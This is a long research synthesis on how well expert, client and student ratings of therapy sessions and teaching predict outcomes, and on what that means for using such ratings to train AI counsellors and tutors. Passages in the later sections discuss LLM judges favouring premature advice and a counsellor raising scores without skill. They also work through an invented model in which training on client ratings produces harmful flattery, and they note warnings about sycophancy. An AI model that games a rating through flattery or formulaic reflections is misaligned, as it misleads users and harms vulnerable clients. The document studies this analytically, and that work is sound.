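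Training does not guarantee agreement either. Roth and colleagues had six tutors from the same CBT course score 25 recordings. All were experienced therapists who met annually to keep their marking consistent, but their reliability on the CTS-R was only .42. Differences in strictness lower that figure, but the average correlation between two tutors, which constant differences in strictness do not affect, was almost the same at .44. The tutors were ranking the sessions differently, which the group-relative method does not correct because it cancels out only differences in strictness.

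The tutors' written explanations show why they differed. When a therapist did something well early and badly later, some tutors averaged the two, and others scored the best or worst example. When a therapist set up a technique skilfully but applied it to something not central to the client's problem, some tutors gave a high score for the skill and others gave a low one for the choice. Sometimes one tutor noticed an important theme that the therapist and the other tutors had missed. More detailed instructions might settle the first two kinds of disagreement, but not the third.

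Raters agree more on whether a session passes than on its exact score. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes*, the reliability of raters' scores was .61 across 15 sessions, but they agreed in 93% of cases on whether the session had reached the passing score of 40. This is reassuring for a course that certifies therapists, but less useful for training a model, which may have to learn from four sessions that would all get the same pass-or-fail rating.

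### What averaging can do

A developer can get a steadier score by averaging several raters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is .25, the average of nine raters has a reliability of 9 × .25 / (1 + 8 × .25) = .75, and the average of twelve has a reliability of 3 / 3.75 = .80. With r = .25, a quarter of the variance in one rater's scores comes from real differences between sessions and three-quarters comes from rater error. Averaging nine raters divides the error variance by nine, which makes it a third as large as the variance from real differences, so real differences account for three-quarters of the total.

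| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Nine raters | Raters needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .59 (Vallis and colleagues) | .74 | .93 | 3 |
| .42 (Roth and colleagues) | .59 | .87 | 6 |
| .25 | .40 | .75 | 12 |
| .03 | .06 | .22 | 130 |

Rayson and colleagues recommend two assessors for each session. With two, Roth's tutors would be only as reliable as a single rater in the 1986 study. The formula fits real panels. Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, compared three coders on 15-minute samples and found a reliability of .76 for one coder and .90 for the average of all three, as predicted.

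Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, found results close to the last two rows of the table when they studied AI counsellors. They generated 18 counselling sessions in Japanese between a language model and a simulated client with a problem at work. Fifteen experts, 11 of whom had at least ten years of counselling experience, scored the sessions on overall quality and on scales adapted from the MITI's four overall scores. The researchers chose not to train the experts to score alike, and used the experts' average scores as the standard.

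A single expert's ratings had a reliability of .20 to .26 on four of the scales and .03 on the fifth, softening sustain talk. Averaging the ratings of all 15 experts would give a reliability of .79 to .84 on the four scales, but only .30 on the fifth. Each session actually had eight to ten ratings, and the average of nine would have an estimated reliability of roughly .69 to .76 on the four scales and .22 on the fifth.

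The reliability of .03 probably has more to do with the clients than with the experts. Experts found the simulated clients compliant, repetitive and rarely resistant, so the counsellors had hardly any sustain talk to soften. Reliability depends on how much sessions really differ, as well as on how carefully people rate them. If the variance between sessions and the variance from rater error are both 1, reliability is .50. If the variance between sessions falls to .25, reliability drops to .20 with the same raters. This could easily happen in training, where one model talks to the same client several times. Studies of varied human therapists may therefore overstate how reliable expert ratings would be in training.

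### Where LLM judges parted from the experts

Kiuchi and colleagues also had four LLM judges score each session three times. Each judge's repeated scores were often more consistent than the scores from different experts, with reliabilities across runs from .33 to .96. But all four judges rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale.

Constant generosity in the ratings would cancel out in training. Comparing two of the counsellors, both versions of GPT-4-turbo, reveals a bigger problem. The researchers told one only to be supportive and encouraging, and it gave a lot of early advice. The other had to ask its questions in a set order and make two reflections before each one.

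| Rater | Overall: supportive prompt | Overall: structured prompt | Partnership: supportive prompt | Partnership: structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

On overall quality, three of the four judges gave a higher average to the counsellor the experts thought was worse, although for Claude Opus 4.8 the difference was tiny. Training on the scores from GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 could push a model towards quick advice. On partnership, all four judges ranked the counsellors in the same order as the experts.

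In their written reasons, the judges often credited sessions for respectful wording, tidy structure and rapid progress to a plan. Experts who read the same sessions criticised premature advice and shallow reflection of feelings. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged formulaic wording or a lack of emotional depth, but hardly lowered its scores for it. The instructions may partly explain the difference. For overall quality, the judges had to look for acceptance, empathy, openness, genuineness and belief in the client's strengths, and a counsellor can show all of these while giving advice too soon. The partnership instructions instead described specific conduct, such as taking the expert role for most of the session.

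The structured prompt shows how a counsellor can improve a score without having the skill the score is meant to measure. The prompt required two reflections, which probably helped to raise the experts' ratings, but many of the reflections only paraphrased the client, and the experts found the sequence monotonous.

### What raters miss and what they bring

Even a perfect panel can judge only from the recording or transcript. Young and Beck warned that depressed patients often say they understand simply to comply. A rater can credit the therapist for checking the patient's understanding, but can't find out whether the patient meant the answer. Ruth agreed to keep a nightly record "without much warmth", which a transcript might not show. A client may also have kept quiet about what mattered most. If the counsellor sets homework, the rater needs a later recording to learn whether the client did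 it.

Raters also judge sessions by the standards of their own training. If they follow the descriptions on the CTRS strictly, a therapist from another school who uses no CBT techniques and sets no relevant homework gets 0 on the last three items. That therapist can score at most 48, and would need to average 5 on the other eight items to reach the pass mark of 40. The low total would correctly show that the session was not good CBT, but it would be little evidence of whether it was good therapy. A rater trained in motivational interviewing might likewise object to Ruth's homework if she had not yet decided that she wanted to change.

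Such differences can persist among people with similar training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three US-trained psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health after a long session to align their scoring. The reliability of their ratings ranged from .087 to .295. The researchers attribute this to principled disagreement about what an AI should do, and doubt that better calibration would resolve it. They may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot show how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time.

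When experts disagree on principle, the average rating of a large panel can be very reliable and still describe a compromise that none of them would recommend. Averaging also does not remove preferences shared by a panel that all trained in one school, since the Spearman-Brown formula counts whatever the raters have in common as real quality.

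## Which ratings predict whether therapy clients improve

A panel can agree that a session was good and still be wrong about whether it will help the client, so researchers compare ratings with how clients are doing when therapy ends. They have done this hundreds of times for the alliance and several dozen times for expert ratings of technique. Clients' ratings of the alliance predict improvement slightly better, but the difference is so small that it could be due to how researchers collected the data.

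### Ratings of the relationship

Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 samples, covering about 30,000 adult clients, from research published between 1978 and 2017. The average correlation between alliance and outcome was .278, and only 2% of the samples had a negative correlation. The researchers looked for signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished and found none.

The correlation varies a good deal between samples, and chance explains only about 30% of that variation. Some of the rest depends on why people came to therapy. The correlation averaged .14 in treatment for drug and alcohol problems and .15 for eating disorders, compared with .24 to .32 for other diagnoses. The type of therapy made no clear difference.

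Clients' ratings of the alliance correlated .25 with outcome, while ratings by outside observers and by therapists each correlated .22. These figures are lower than .278 because they come from a stricter calculation that accounts for studies reporting several correlations. The differences between raters were not statistically significant (p = .078). If all raters predicted outcome equally well, differences at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time.

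Observers' ratings of a session's goals, tasks and bond predict outcome almost as well as clients' ratings do. This is surprising because experts find it especially hard to agree when rating the therapeutic relationship. Observers and clients may be noticing different things that each help predict how therapy will go.

The link also holds in remote therapy. In 23 samples conducted by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was .275. In *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance*, people with mild to moderate depression used a web programme, with or without human guidance, and rated their alliance early on. After the researchers controlled for initial depression, the rating correlated .26 with change in symptoms in the unguided group and .16 in the guided group. Among guided users, agreement on tasks correlated .27 with change, but the bond did not correlate with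 it (.00). One study cannot establish that the bond is unimportant, but a developer might want to keep the subscales separate, because training on the total would reward a model as much for being liked as for giving people useful things to do.

### Ratings of technique

Expert ratings of technique predict outcome less well. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies in which trained raters scored recordings or transcripts of therapy. It analysed adherence and competence separately, and also split the studies by how each handled therapists with several clients.

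Suppose a therapist's clients all do well because she is unusually warm, and she is also good at CBT techniques. An analysis that ignores which clients share a therapist will make her technique look responsible for their improvement. A hierarchical analysis groups clients by therapist and allows for some therapists getting better results overall.

The table shows these results alongside those for the alliance. The last column converts each correlation into the number of clients, out of every 100 with above-median ratings, who would have better-than-median outcomes. That number would be 50 if the rating were unrelated to outcome.

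| Rating | Correlation with outcome | Clients in the better half, per 100 rated above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance, by clients | .25 | 58 |
| Alliance, by observers | .22 | 57 |
| Alliance, by therapists | .22 | 57 |
| Competence, by experts (non-hierarchical) | .17 | 55 |
| Competence, by experts (hierarchical) | .03 | 51 |
| Adherence, by experts (non-hierarchical) | .06 | 52 |
| Adherence, by experts (hierarchical) | .04 | 51 |

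Only one of the four figures for technique, the .17, differs significantly from zero. The hierarchical figure for competence, .03, may be more relevant to a developer, though, because a model in training resembles a single therapist. The group-relative method compares one model's sessions with each other, so it cannot use differences between therapists. If competence ratings predict outcome mainly because the better therapists are better at many things, the ratings will help little in choosing among one model's sessions. There is too little evidence to tell whether this is the case. The .03 comes from seven samples with 517 clients, and its 95% confidence interval (−.15 to .21) includes both zero and .17.

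Power and colleagues also pooled results for integrity, a score that combines adherence and competence and sometimes includes whether the therapist avoided methods from other schools. Integrity correlated significantly with outcome, at .15 in the non-hierarchical studies and .23 in the hierarchical ones. But these results come from four and three samples, respectively, and researchers did not define integrity consistently.

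An earlier meta-analysis, *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010), was less favourable to expert ratings. It found correlations with outcome of .02 for adherence and .07 for competence, neither of them significant. Power and colleagues suggest that older studies lowered these correlations by using crude measures of skill, such as counts of how often a therapist made a certain kind of remark. Webb and colleagues also found that competence predicted outcome less well in studies that controlled for the alliance, so some of what experts rate as skill may be a good relationship with the client. This is likely with forms such as the CTRS, which include items on warmth and understanding in the total score.

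Individual studies disagree widely. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports the most favourable result for expert ratings. Five raters scored two sessions per patient on a scale written for that treatment, while other assessors judged the outcome. Competence predicted outcome strongly, with standardised regression coefficients of .79 and .59 on two outcome measures. A specialised scale may measure skills that a general one misses. Power and colleagues likewise found the strongest links between competence and outcome in treatment for anxiety and in cognitive therapy, but they found a negative link in treatment for addiction.

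Results from ordinary clinics are weaker. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, the study that tested therapists with an actor, followed 85 patients in Stockholm. The patients improved considerably, but neither their therapists' competence scores nor experts' ratings of adherence in the fifth session predicted who improved most. Only 23 therapists treated patients in the study, so there were few competence scores to compare. The patients' own alliance ratings from the fifth session did not predict improvement either, so the study gives no reason to prefer the client's score to the expert's. Those alliance ratings averaged 75 out of 84, which left little room for differences between patients.

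Branson and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1,247 patients and 43 CBT therapists, also in routine care. According to *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, they found no association between competence and outcome. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* adds that the most competent tenth of the therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth the worst. Each of these groups had only about four therapists, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, expert ratings might identify very good and very bad counselling but not reliably rank the sessions in between.

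Disagreement among raters also weakens the correlation. A standard correction estimates what a perfectly reliable rating would achieve:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Correcting for the unreliability of the ratings raises the correlation of .17 for competence. It rises to .17 / √.65 = .21 with a reliability of .65, the median in the review that Roth and colleagues cite, and to .26 with the .42 that Roth's own tutors reached. A developer could recover part of that difference by averaging several raters' scores. Trials may also understate the value of competence because they select, train and supervise their therapists, which excludes most of the bad therapy that an expert would rate poorly.

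The difference between client and expert ratings therefore depends partly on what each group rates. Outsiders' ratings of the therapeutic relationship, or alliance, predict improvement about as well as clients' ratings do. Their ratings of technique predict it somewhat less well, at least with the reliability that ordinary raters achieve. Ratings of alliance and technique overlap only a little. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, clients' alliance ratings correlated only .20 with experts' ratings of competence. A developer who wants outside ratings could ask for ratings of the alliance as well as technique.

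### Relief during a text session

Most of these studies cover spoken therapy over many weeks. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) examined 6,589 hour-long text sessions in Japanese, a format closer to a conversation with a chatbot. Professional counsellors and trainees ran the sessions and also played the clients. The person playing the client rated the counsellor on 20 items, for a maximum of 100 points. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the distress in each block of the client's messages from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Two people labelled a sample of the same messages, and the model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

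Inaba subtracted the average distress in the first half of a session from the average in the second half, so a negative number means distress fell. The client's score correlated with this change at −.269. On average, distress fell by 0.20 points in the third of sessions with the highest scores, fell by 0.05 in the middle third, and rose by 0.14 in the lowest third.

This is about as strong as the link between alliance and outcome, but the study measured relief within an hour, which is a poor guide to improvement over months. If the counsellor had praised Ruth's plan to resign, she would probably have sounded happier by the end of the session, but she would still have been out of work the next Monday. The clients were also acting, so the person who gave the score had decided how distressed the client would sound. The result shows that clients' scores follow how they feel during a conversation,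 which a developer could also estimate from the text.

### When one person supplies both scores

Therapy has no equivalent of a school exam, so most studies ask clients how they are. In Flückiger's analysis, 204 samples used clients' own reports of outcome and 66 used independent observers. Clients who tend to describe things positively may praise the therapist and play down their symptoms, which would create a correlation between alliance and outcome even if the alliance did nothing for them. Measuring change in symptoms removes some of this bias, because such clients are likely to play down their symptoms both times. It does not help when clients who have grown fond of the therapist report more progress out of loyalty.

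The correlation remains about as strong when someone other than the client judges the outcome, which suggests that this same-source bias does not explain most of it. Flückiger and colleagues found an average correlation of .25 when clients reported the outcome, .22 when independent observers did, .29 when therapists did, and .23 for other sources, such as days of sobriety or return to hospital. These differences were not significant. The averages are only a rough test because they combine alliance ratings from clients, therapists and observers, but clients supplied alliance ratings in about three-quarters of the samples.

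The association therefore holds, but clients' ratings may not predict improvement better than other raters' do. The drop from .25 to .22 with an independent judge of outcome is as large as the gap between clients and observers as raters of the alliance. The comparison with competence needs the same caution. Where a study had both kinds of outcome, Power and colleagues used the independent one rather than the client's report, so a fairer comparison might be .22 against .17. Timing, however, favors competence, because they also preferred expert ratings from late in therapy, which usually predict better, while most of the alliance ratings came from the first five sessions.

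### When improvement comes first

Clients who are already improving may well rate their alliance with the therapist more highly, in which case the alliance score would predict outcome only because it reflected progress so far. Alliance ratings from the first five sessions correlated .22 with outcome and those from near the end of therapy correlated .30, which fits this explanation. But measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly whatever the cause, so the pattern does not prove that improvement came first.

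Researchers have tried to adjust for the effect of earlier progress. Flückiger's 2018 analysis included 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without adjustment for factors such as how ill clients were at the start or how much they had improved early on. Adjustment lowered the average correlation from .25 to .22, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that early improvement is not the main explanation, although each research team chose which factors to adjust for and may have missed important ones.

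Rating the alliance after the first session leaves less time for improvement to affect the rating. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* reports that patients being treated for post-traumatic stress who rated the first session's alliance higher had milder symptoms at the last session, even after the researchers controlled for how severe the symptoms had been at the start (standardised coefficient −.19). The therapists' ratings, which developers are least likely to collect, predicted final symptoms more strongly (−.29), so clients' ratings are not always the better predictor.

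A stricter method is to track each client from session to session. Researchers test whether a higher alliance rating than usual for that client predicts fewer symptoms at the next session, after accounting for current symptoms, and whether an unusually good week predicts a higher alliance rating next time. In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2022) combined individual clients' records from several studies and found that, early in treatment, a good alliance seems to help clients improve and improvement seems to strengthen the alliance.

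How much this matters to a developer depends on which sessions the training compares. If users who were already recovering rate a model highly, training rewards the model for progress it did not cause. The group-relative method avoids this when every session in a group starts from the same point with the same client, because earlier progress is then the same for all of them. Developers can easily arrange this with simulated clients, but a real client cannot repeat a session from the same starting point.

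### One client's score and a therapist's average

Rilveria could not tell whether a high alliance score came from the client, the therapist or a good match, because each therapist had only one client. Van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these three sources in *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, a study of 203 clients aged 13 to 23 and their 61 therapists. Client and therapist each completed a 12-item alliance questionnaire after the first session. Four months later, the researchers classed outcomes as favourable or not, based on the client's reported mental health problems or drug and alcohol use.

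Clients of the same therapist hardly agreed about that therapist, with differences between therapists accounting for only 0.8% of the variance in clients' ratings. For each point a client rated the alliance above the ratings of the therapist's other clients, the odds of a favourable outcome were 10% higher. Neither a therapist's average rating from clients nor the therapist's own ratings predicted outcome.

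The individual client's score may not be the only one that matters. Therapists' averages cannot predict much if they barely differ, and with about three clients per therapist, each average was also imprecise. The study also could not tell whether a client's high score reflected a good match with the therapist or a general tendency to rate people highly. A hopeful client might both improve more and give higher ratings, whoever the therapist was. The model did not adjust for how severe clients' problems were at the start, so those with milder problems may also have had an advantage.

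Other studies find that averages matter. *Therapist-level moderation of within- and between-therapist process-outcome associations* followed 212 outpatients and 42 therapists, and found that therapists with better average alliances had clients who improved more. Among clients of the same therapist, those with a better alliance did not improve more, the opposite of the pattern among van Benthem's young clients. In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) looked at 152 studies and used the number of patients per therapist as an indirect sign of how much therapists contribute. This ratio affected the strength of the correlation between alliance and outcome, even after controlling for who rated each. They concluded that the therapist's contribution matters.

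The studies conflict on whether therapists' average ratings predict outcome, and the one with the broadest evidence uses the least direct measure, so the question is unsettled. If the averages predict outcome, a counselling model's average rating across many clients could help a developer decide which of two versions to release. But if only differences between individual clients' ratings predict it, a high average may just mean that the model attracted clients who were going to do well anyway.

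### From correlation to optimisation

Even a correlation free of all these problems would come from comparing different clients or different therapists, whereas training compares several things a model could say to the same client. Zilcha-Mano and Fisher (2022) draw a related distinction in *Distinct roles of state-like and trait-like patient–therapist alliance in psychotherapy*. Trait-like differences in alliance are stable differences between clients, some of whom form good relationships more easily than others. State-like changes happen within one client's treatment as the alliance strengthens or weakens. The paper cites research and simulations suggesting that the general correlation cannot show what strengthening a particular client's alliance would do.

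Human therapists also weren't trying to maximise the score. A small invented model shows why this matters. Suppose two things raise a client's rating, real help and flattery, and that flattery does some harm:

rating = help + flattery + error

outcome = help − 0.5 × flattery + everything else

Human therapists vary a lot in how much they help their clients but only a little in how much they flatter them, because few flatter them much. In a simple example, help has a variance of 1, flattery has a variance of 0.09, and the two are unrelated. If the error in the rating has a variance of 1 and everything else that affects outcome has a variance of 6, rating and outcome correlate at .25, as in the real studies. Outcomes in these data are, on average, 0.46 points better for each extra point of rating.

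Suppose a developer trains a model on the rating, and flattery is easier to increase than help. The model adds four points of flattery and no help, so the rating rises by four points. Based on the human data, we would expect outcome to improve by about 1.8 points, but it falls by 2. The correlation was accurate for the therapists in the study, but they used so little flattery that it showed almost nothing about flattery's effect.

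The same calculation applies to expert ratings, with flattery replaced by anything that impresses a supervisor without helping the client, such as formulaic reflections. A developer cannot tell from the correlations in the table which score would hold up better under training, because that depends on how easily a model can raise each score without helping clients.

Inaba's data suggest what a model might learn from clients' scores. Counsellors in the top third of sessions used more affirmation, which means praising a client's strengths, efforts or actions. It made up 9.9% of their messages, compared with 6.5% in the bottom third. They also asked fewer questions (29% of messages, compared with 37%). Distress also tended to fall more in sessions with more affirmation. Most of these counsellors presumably had a reason for their praise, but a model could raise its score more easily by praising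 everything. Inaba warns that indiscriminate praise from a language model could turn into sycophancy.

An experiment could show whether raising the alliance score helps clients, but psychologists have found this hard to test. Flückiger and colleagues note that nobody can ethically assign clients to a poor alliance. Researchers can instead try to improve the alliance for some clients and compare them with the rest. In an earlier trial with the same young clients, van Benthem and colleagues added a client feedback programme to usual treatment, but it improved neither alliance nor outcome. The trial therefore could not show whether a better alliance would have improved outcomes.

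Developers of AI counsellors can run the experiment more easily by training one version of a model on clients' ratings and another on experts' ratings, randomly assigning clients to the two versions, and comparing which group is better off some months later. Neither group would need a counsellor designed to be bad.

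## Which ratings predict whether students learn

Education researchers can compare ratings with exam results, which can measure learning independently of the rater's opinion. Therapy researchers seldom have such an independent measure. University students' overall ratings of their instructors are a poor guide to how much the students learned. Schoolchildren's answers to more specific questions predict learning modestly, and sometimes better than trained observers' scores do.

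### Many sections, one exam

Large universities often teach a course in many sections, each with its own instructor. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, describe how researchers use these sections to test student ratings. Ideally, the university assigns students to sections at random, every section follows the same outline, and all students sit the same final exam. Students rate their instructor before the exam. Researchers average the ratings and the exam marks within each section, then correlate the two averages across sections. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, the better-rated sections should have higher exam marks.

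Researchers can rarely assign students to sections at random, and a section full of able students may do well whoever teaches it. Some studies therefore predict each student's mark from earlier results and compare sections by how far their students exceed the prediction. Supporters and critics of student ratings generally agree that this multisection design is the best test available. But each section counts as one observation, so a course with 1,000 students in five sections provides only five data points.

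In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 multisection studies and reported a correlation of .43 between students' overall ratings of the instructor and their achievement. That is well above the .25 that Flückiger and colleagues found between clients' alliance ratings and outcome. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers", and later reviews and handbooks for new lecturers presented the finding as settled.

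### How the correlation shrank

Cohen gave every study equal weight, although more than a third had ten or fewer sections. Correlations from so few sections are erratic. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology by the same researcher, each with five sections, had correlations of .89 and −.80. The largest study in the later analysis by Uttl and colleagues covered 190 sections of microeconomics and had a correlation of .04.

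Small studies also need extreme results to reach statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, a study with five sections needs a correlation of at least .88, one with ten needs .63, and one with 30 needs .36. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate whatever correlation exists. Journals with only this preference would also publish strong negative correlations, and a few did appear. But the published correlations would skew positive if the true correlation were slightly positive or if journals also preferred positive results.

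Uttl and colleagues tested for this by plotting each study's correlation against its size and using the trend to estimate what a study of unlimited size would find. The estimate for Cohen's data was .27. They then searched the literature again and found 97 multisection studies. A follow-up paper, *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, gives the corrected results as .12 for all the studies and −.06 for those that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability. The last column of the table uses the same conversion as the therapy results, with 50 meaning no relationship.

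| Analysis | Correlation between ratings and learning | Sections in the better half for exam results, per 100 rated above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen (1981) | .43 | 64 |
| Cohen's data, corrected for small studies | .27 | 59 |
| All 97 studies, corrected | .12 | 54 |
| Studies adjusting for earlier ability, corrected | −.06 | 48 |

Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. The correlation of −.06 supports this best, since its 95% confidence interval (−.17 to .07) includes zero. The interval for the correlation of .12 (.03 to .21) excludes zero, but some of that correlation may come from able students who both do well and rate their instructors highly.

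Defenders of student ratings argue that only students see an instructor teach for a whole term, and for decades they cited the multisection studies as their best evidence. Dennis Clayson, whose 2009 analysis found a correlation of only .13 after weighting studies by size, suggested another possible defence, that ratings may work in some subjects and not in others. The data that Uttl and colleagues collected give this some support. Only eight of their studies had more than 50 sections. After adjusting for earlier ability, the five on economics courses found correlations from −.26 to .15, while the three on other courses found .21, .28 and .29. Eight studies are too few to settle the question, but the large studies that pulled the average down came mostly from economics.

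The follow-up paper attributes some of the high early correlations to conflicts of interest. Several of the researchers owned or worked for organizations that sold rating forms, and often didn't say so. One founder of such a company published six of the studies, with correlations from .18 to .91. None of the six had more than 12 sections, however, so the effect of his financial interest is hard to separate from that of small samples.

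### Ratings and the next course

An instructor can prepare students for a common exam without teaching them much that lasts. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy to see how they did later. The academy assigns students at random to sections of required courses such as calculus, gives every section the same exams, and then requires more advanced courses that build on the first ones.

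Instructors whose students did unusually well in the first course tended to get better ratings, which fits the view of defenders of student ratings. But those students tended to do worse in the advanced courses. Students of more experienced instructors tended to get lower marks in the first course and do better later. The differences were small. An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised marks in the first course by about 0.05 standard deviations.

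*Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Milan, which had also assigned students to classes at random. It measured instructors by their students' performance in later courses, and the more effective instructors received lower ratings on average. The ratings also varied with the weather on the day students filled in the forms. Random assignment rules out the easiest explanation for the results of both studies, that weaker students chose the popular instructors. However, both studies come from selective institutions with unusually rigid timetables, and other universities may differ.

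For an AI tutor, this means an end-of-session quiz can have some of the same faults as a rating. A tutor that drills a student on one type of question could score well on both the quiz and the rating and leave the student less ready for the next topic.

### Learning more and feeling it less

Students may underrate good teaching because it makes them notice what they cannot do. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. For one topic, half the students, chosen at random, attended a polished lecture. The other half attended an active class, where they worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Both classes used the same content and handouts, and the groups swapped for a second topic. After each class, students reported how much they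 felt they had learned and then took a test.

Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test after the active class, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. The researchers suggest that students mistake the ease of following a fluent lecture for understanding, and that they took their struggle in the active class as a sign that they were learning badly.

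This experiment resembles the comparisons made in training more closely than the multisection studies do, because the same students attended both kinds of class. Suppose a developer applies the group-relative method to one lecture and one active session whose scores match these averages. The lecture gets an advantage of +1 and the active session −1 if the reward is the student's feeling of learning, and the signs reverse if the reward is the test score.

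The study covered two class meetings, and students' opinions might change once they saw their exam results. When the researchers explained early in a later course that effort can be a sign of learning, many students came to view active classes more favourably. A developer might get better ratings for a demanding tutor by having it explain why it asks for so much work, but the ratings still would not measure learning accurately.

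### Why lessons may differ from therapy

Ratings predicted therapy outcomes almost as well when independent observers judged the outcomes, so the fact that clients often supply both the rating and the outcome explains little of the difference between therapy and teaching. The two also have different aims. A client who leaves feeling understood and more hopeful already has some of what therapy is meant to provide, but a student who leaves feeling that algebra makes sense may be unable to solve an equation. Reading a clear solution is also more comfortable than attempting the problem and failing at first, but the student may learn less from it.

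Therapy differs from teaching only in degree, because therapists also ask people to do unpleasant things, such as facing what they fear. Ruth disliked the questions that her supervisor admired. Alliance questionnaires partly allow for this, because clients can agree that a task is useful without enjoying it. On university rating forms, students often rate the instructor overall, so they can give high ratings for whatever they liked.

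### Asking schoolchildren

The MET project gave more specific questions to much younger students. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) reports on 1,333 volunteer teachers of mathematics or English in six American school districts. More than 44,500 of their students took part in the Tripod survey and the tests. Trained observers scored each of 7,491 lesson videos with at least three scoring systems. Besides CLASS and the Framework for Teaching, the project used two systems for mathematics lessons and one for English.

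The project measured learning by value-added, which compares students' results with those of similar students elsewhere. A statistical model predicts each student's test score from the previous year's score, the student's background and the make-up of the class. If a class averages 64 and the model predicted 60, it gained 4 points more than expected. The researchers compared ratings from one of a teacher's classes with gains in another, so that one lively or difficult class couldn't influence both.

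Scoring a teacher reliably took several lessons. According to Education Next's *Capturing the Dimensions of Effective Teaching*, observers had 17 to 25 hours of initial training, and 23% of trainees failed the accuracy test at the end. Even so, when one observer scored one lesson, lasting differences between teachers accounted for 14% to 37% of the variation in scores, depending on the observation system. With the Framework for Teaching, this share, known as reliability, rose from 37% for one lesson to 67% for four lessons, each scored by a different observer. Student surveys from a single class reached 66%.

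Children are unlikely to be better judges than trained adults, but there are more of them and they see the teacher all year, so their advantage depends on the size of the group. In *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) estimated reliability for a teacher with four observations and a full set of surveys. In middle schools, with four classes of 20 students, reliability was about .90 for the surveys and about .68 for the Framework observations. In elementary schools, with one class of 20, it was .41 to .51 for the surveys and .40 to .45 for the observations.

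These figures describe how well a score identifies a good teacher. The MET researchers treated differences between a teacher's lessons as noise, but an AI has to learn from those differences in training. A student's rating of the whole year, however reliable, would not help with that, because it doesn't distinguish between lessons.

### Surveys, observers and two kinds of test

Observation scores predicted gains only weakly. For mathematics, their correlations with gains in the teacher's other class ranged from .11 to .18, and adding the student survey with equal weight raised the range to .25 to .32. When teachers were ranked by the Framework alone, students of the top quarter gained about 2.6 months of schooling more in mathematics than students of the bottom quarter. Adding the survey widened the gap to 4.8 months. *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Guarino and Stacy, 2012),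 an independent assessment, also describes the link between observations and value-added as weak but positive.

Measurement error in both the ratings and the gains lowers these correlations, so Mihaly and colleagues estimated the correlations without that error. They looked at both the states' own tests, which relied heavily on multiple choice, and the project's additional tests, which asked students to work through open-ended mathematics problems or explain their answers about a reading passage.

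| Rating | Test | Elementary maths | Elementary English | Middle-school maths | Middle-school English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod survey | State | .33 | .50 | .44 | .29 |
| Framework for Teaching | State | .27 | .28 | .41 | .17 |
| Tripod survey | Open-ended | .19 | .33 | .32 | .16 |
| Framework for Teaching | Open-ended | .10 | .35 | .42 | .30 |

The survey did better in all four groups on the state tests, and the Framework did better in three of the four on the open-ended tests. Most of these estimates have standard errors of around .1, so no single comparison is decisive, and the result may not hold elsewhere. But it weakens the claim that students judge teaching better than observers, because which rating does better seems to depend on what students are supposed to learn. A developer whose tutor is meant to teach reasoning should give more weight to the lower half of the table.

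An overall observation score could predict student learning less well for an AI tutor than for a schoolteacher, because a tutor with one student has no class to manage. *The content, predictive power, and potential bias* (Gill, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) split the observation scores into seven aspects of teaching, and classroom management had the strongest correlation with teachers' underlying value-added, at .28. Getting students to think hard about the material came next at .22, followed by feedback and assessment at .20. The teacher's handling of the content had the weakest correlation, at .13.

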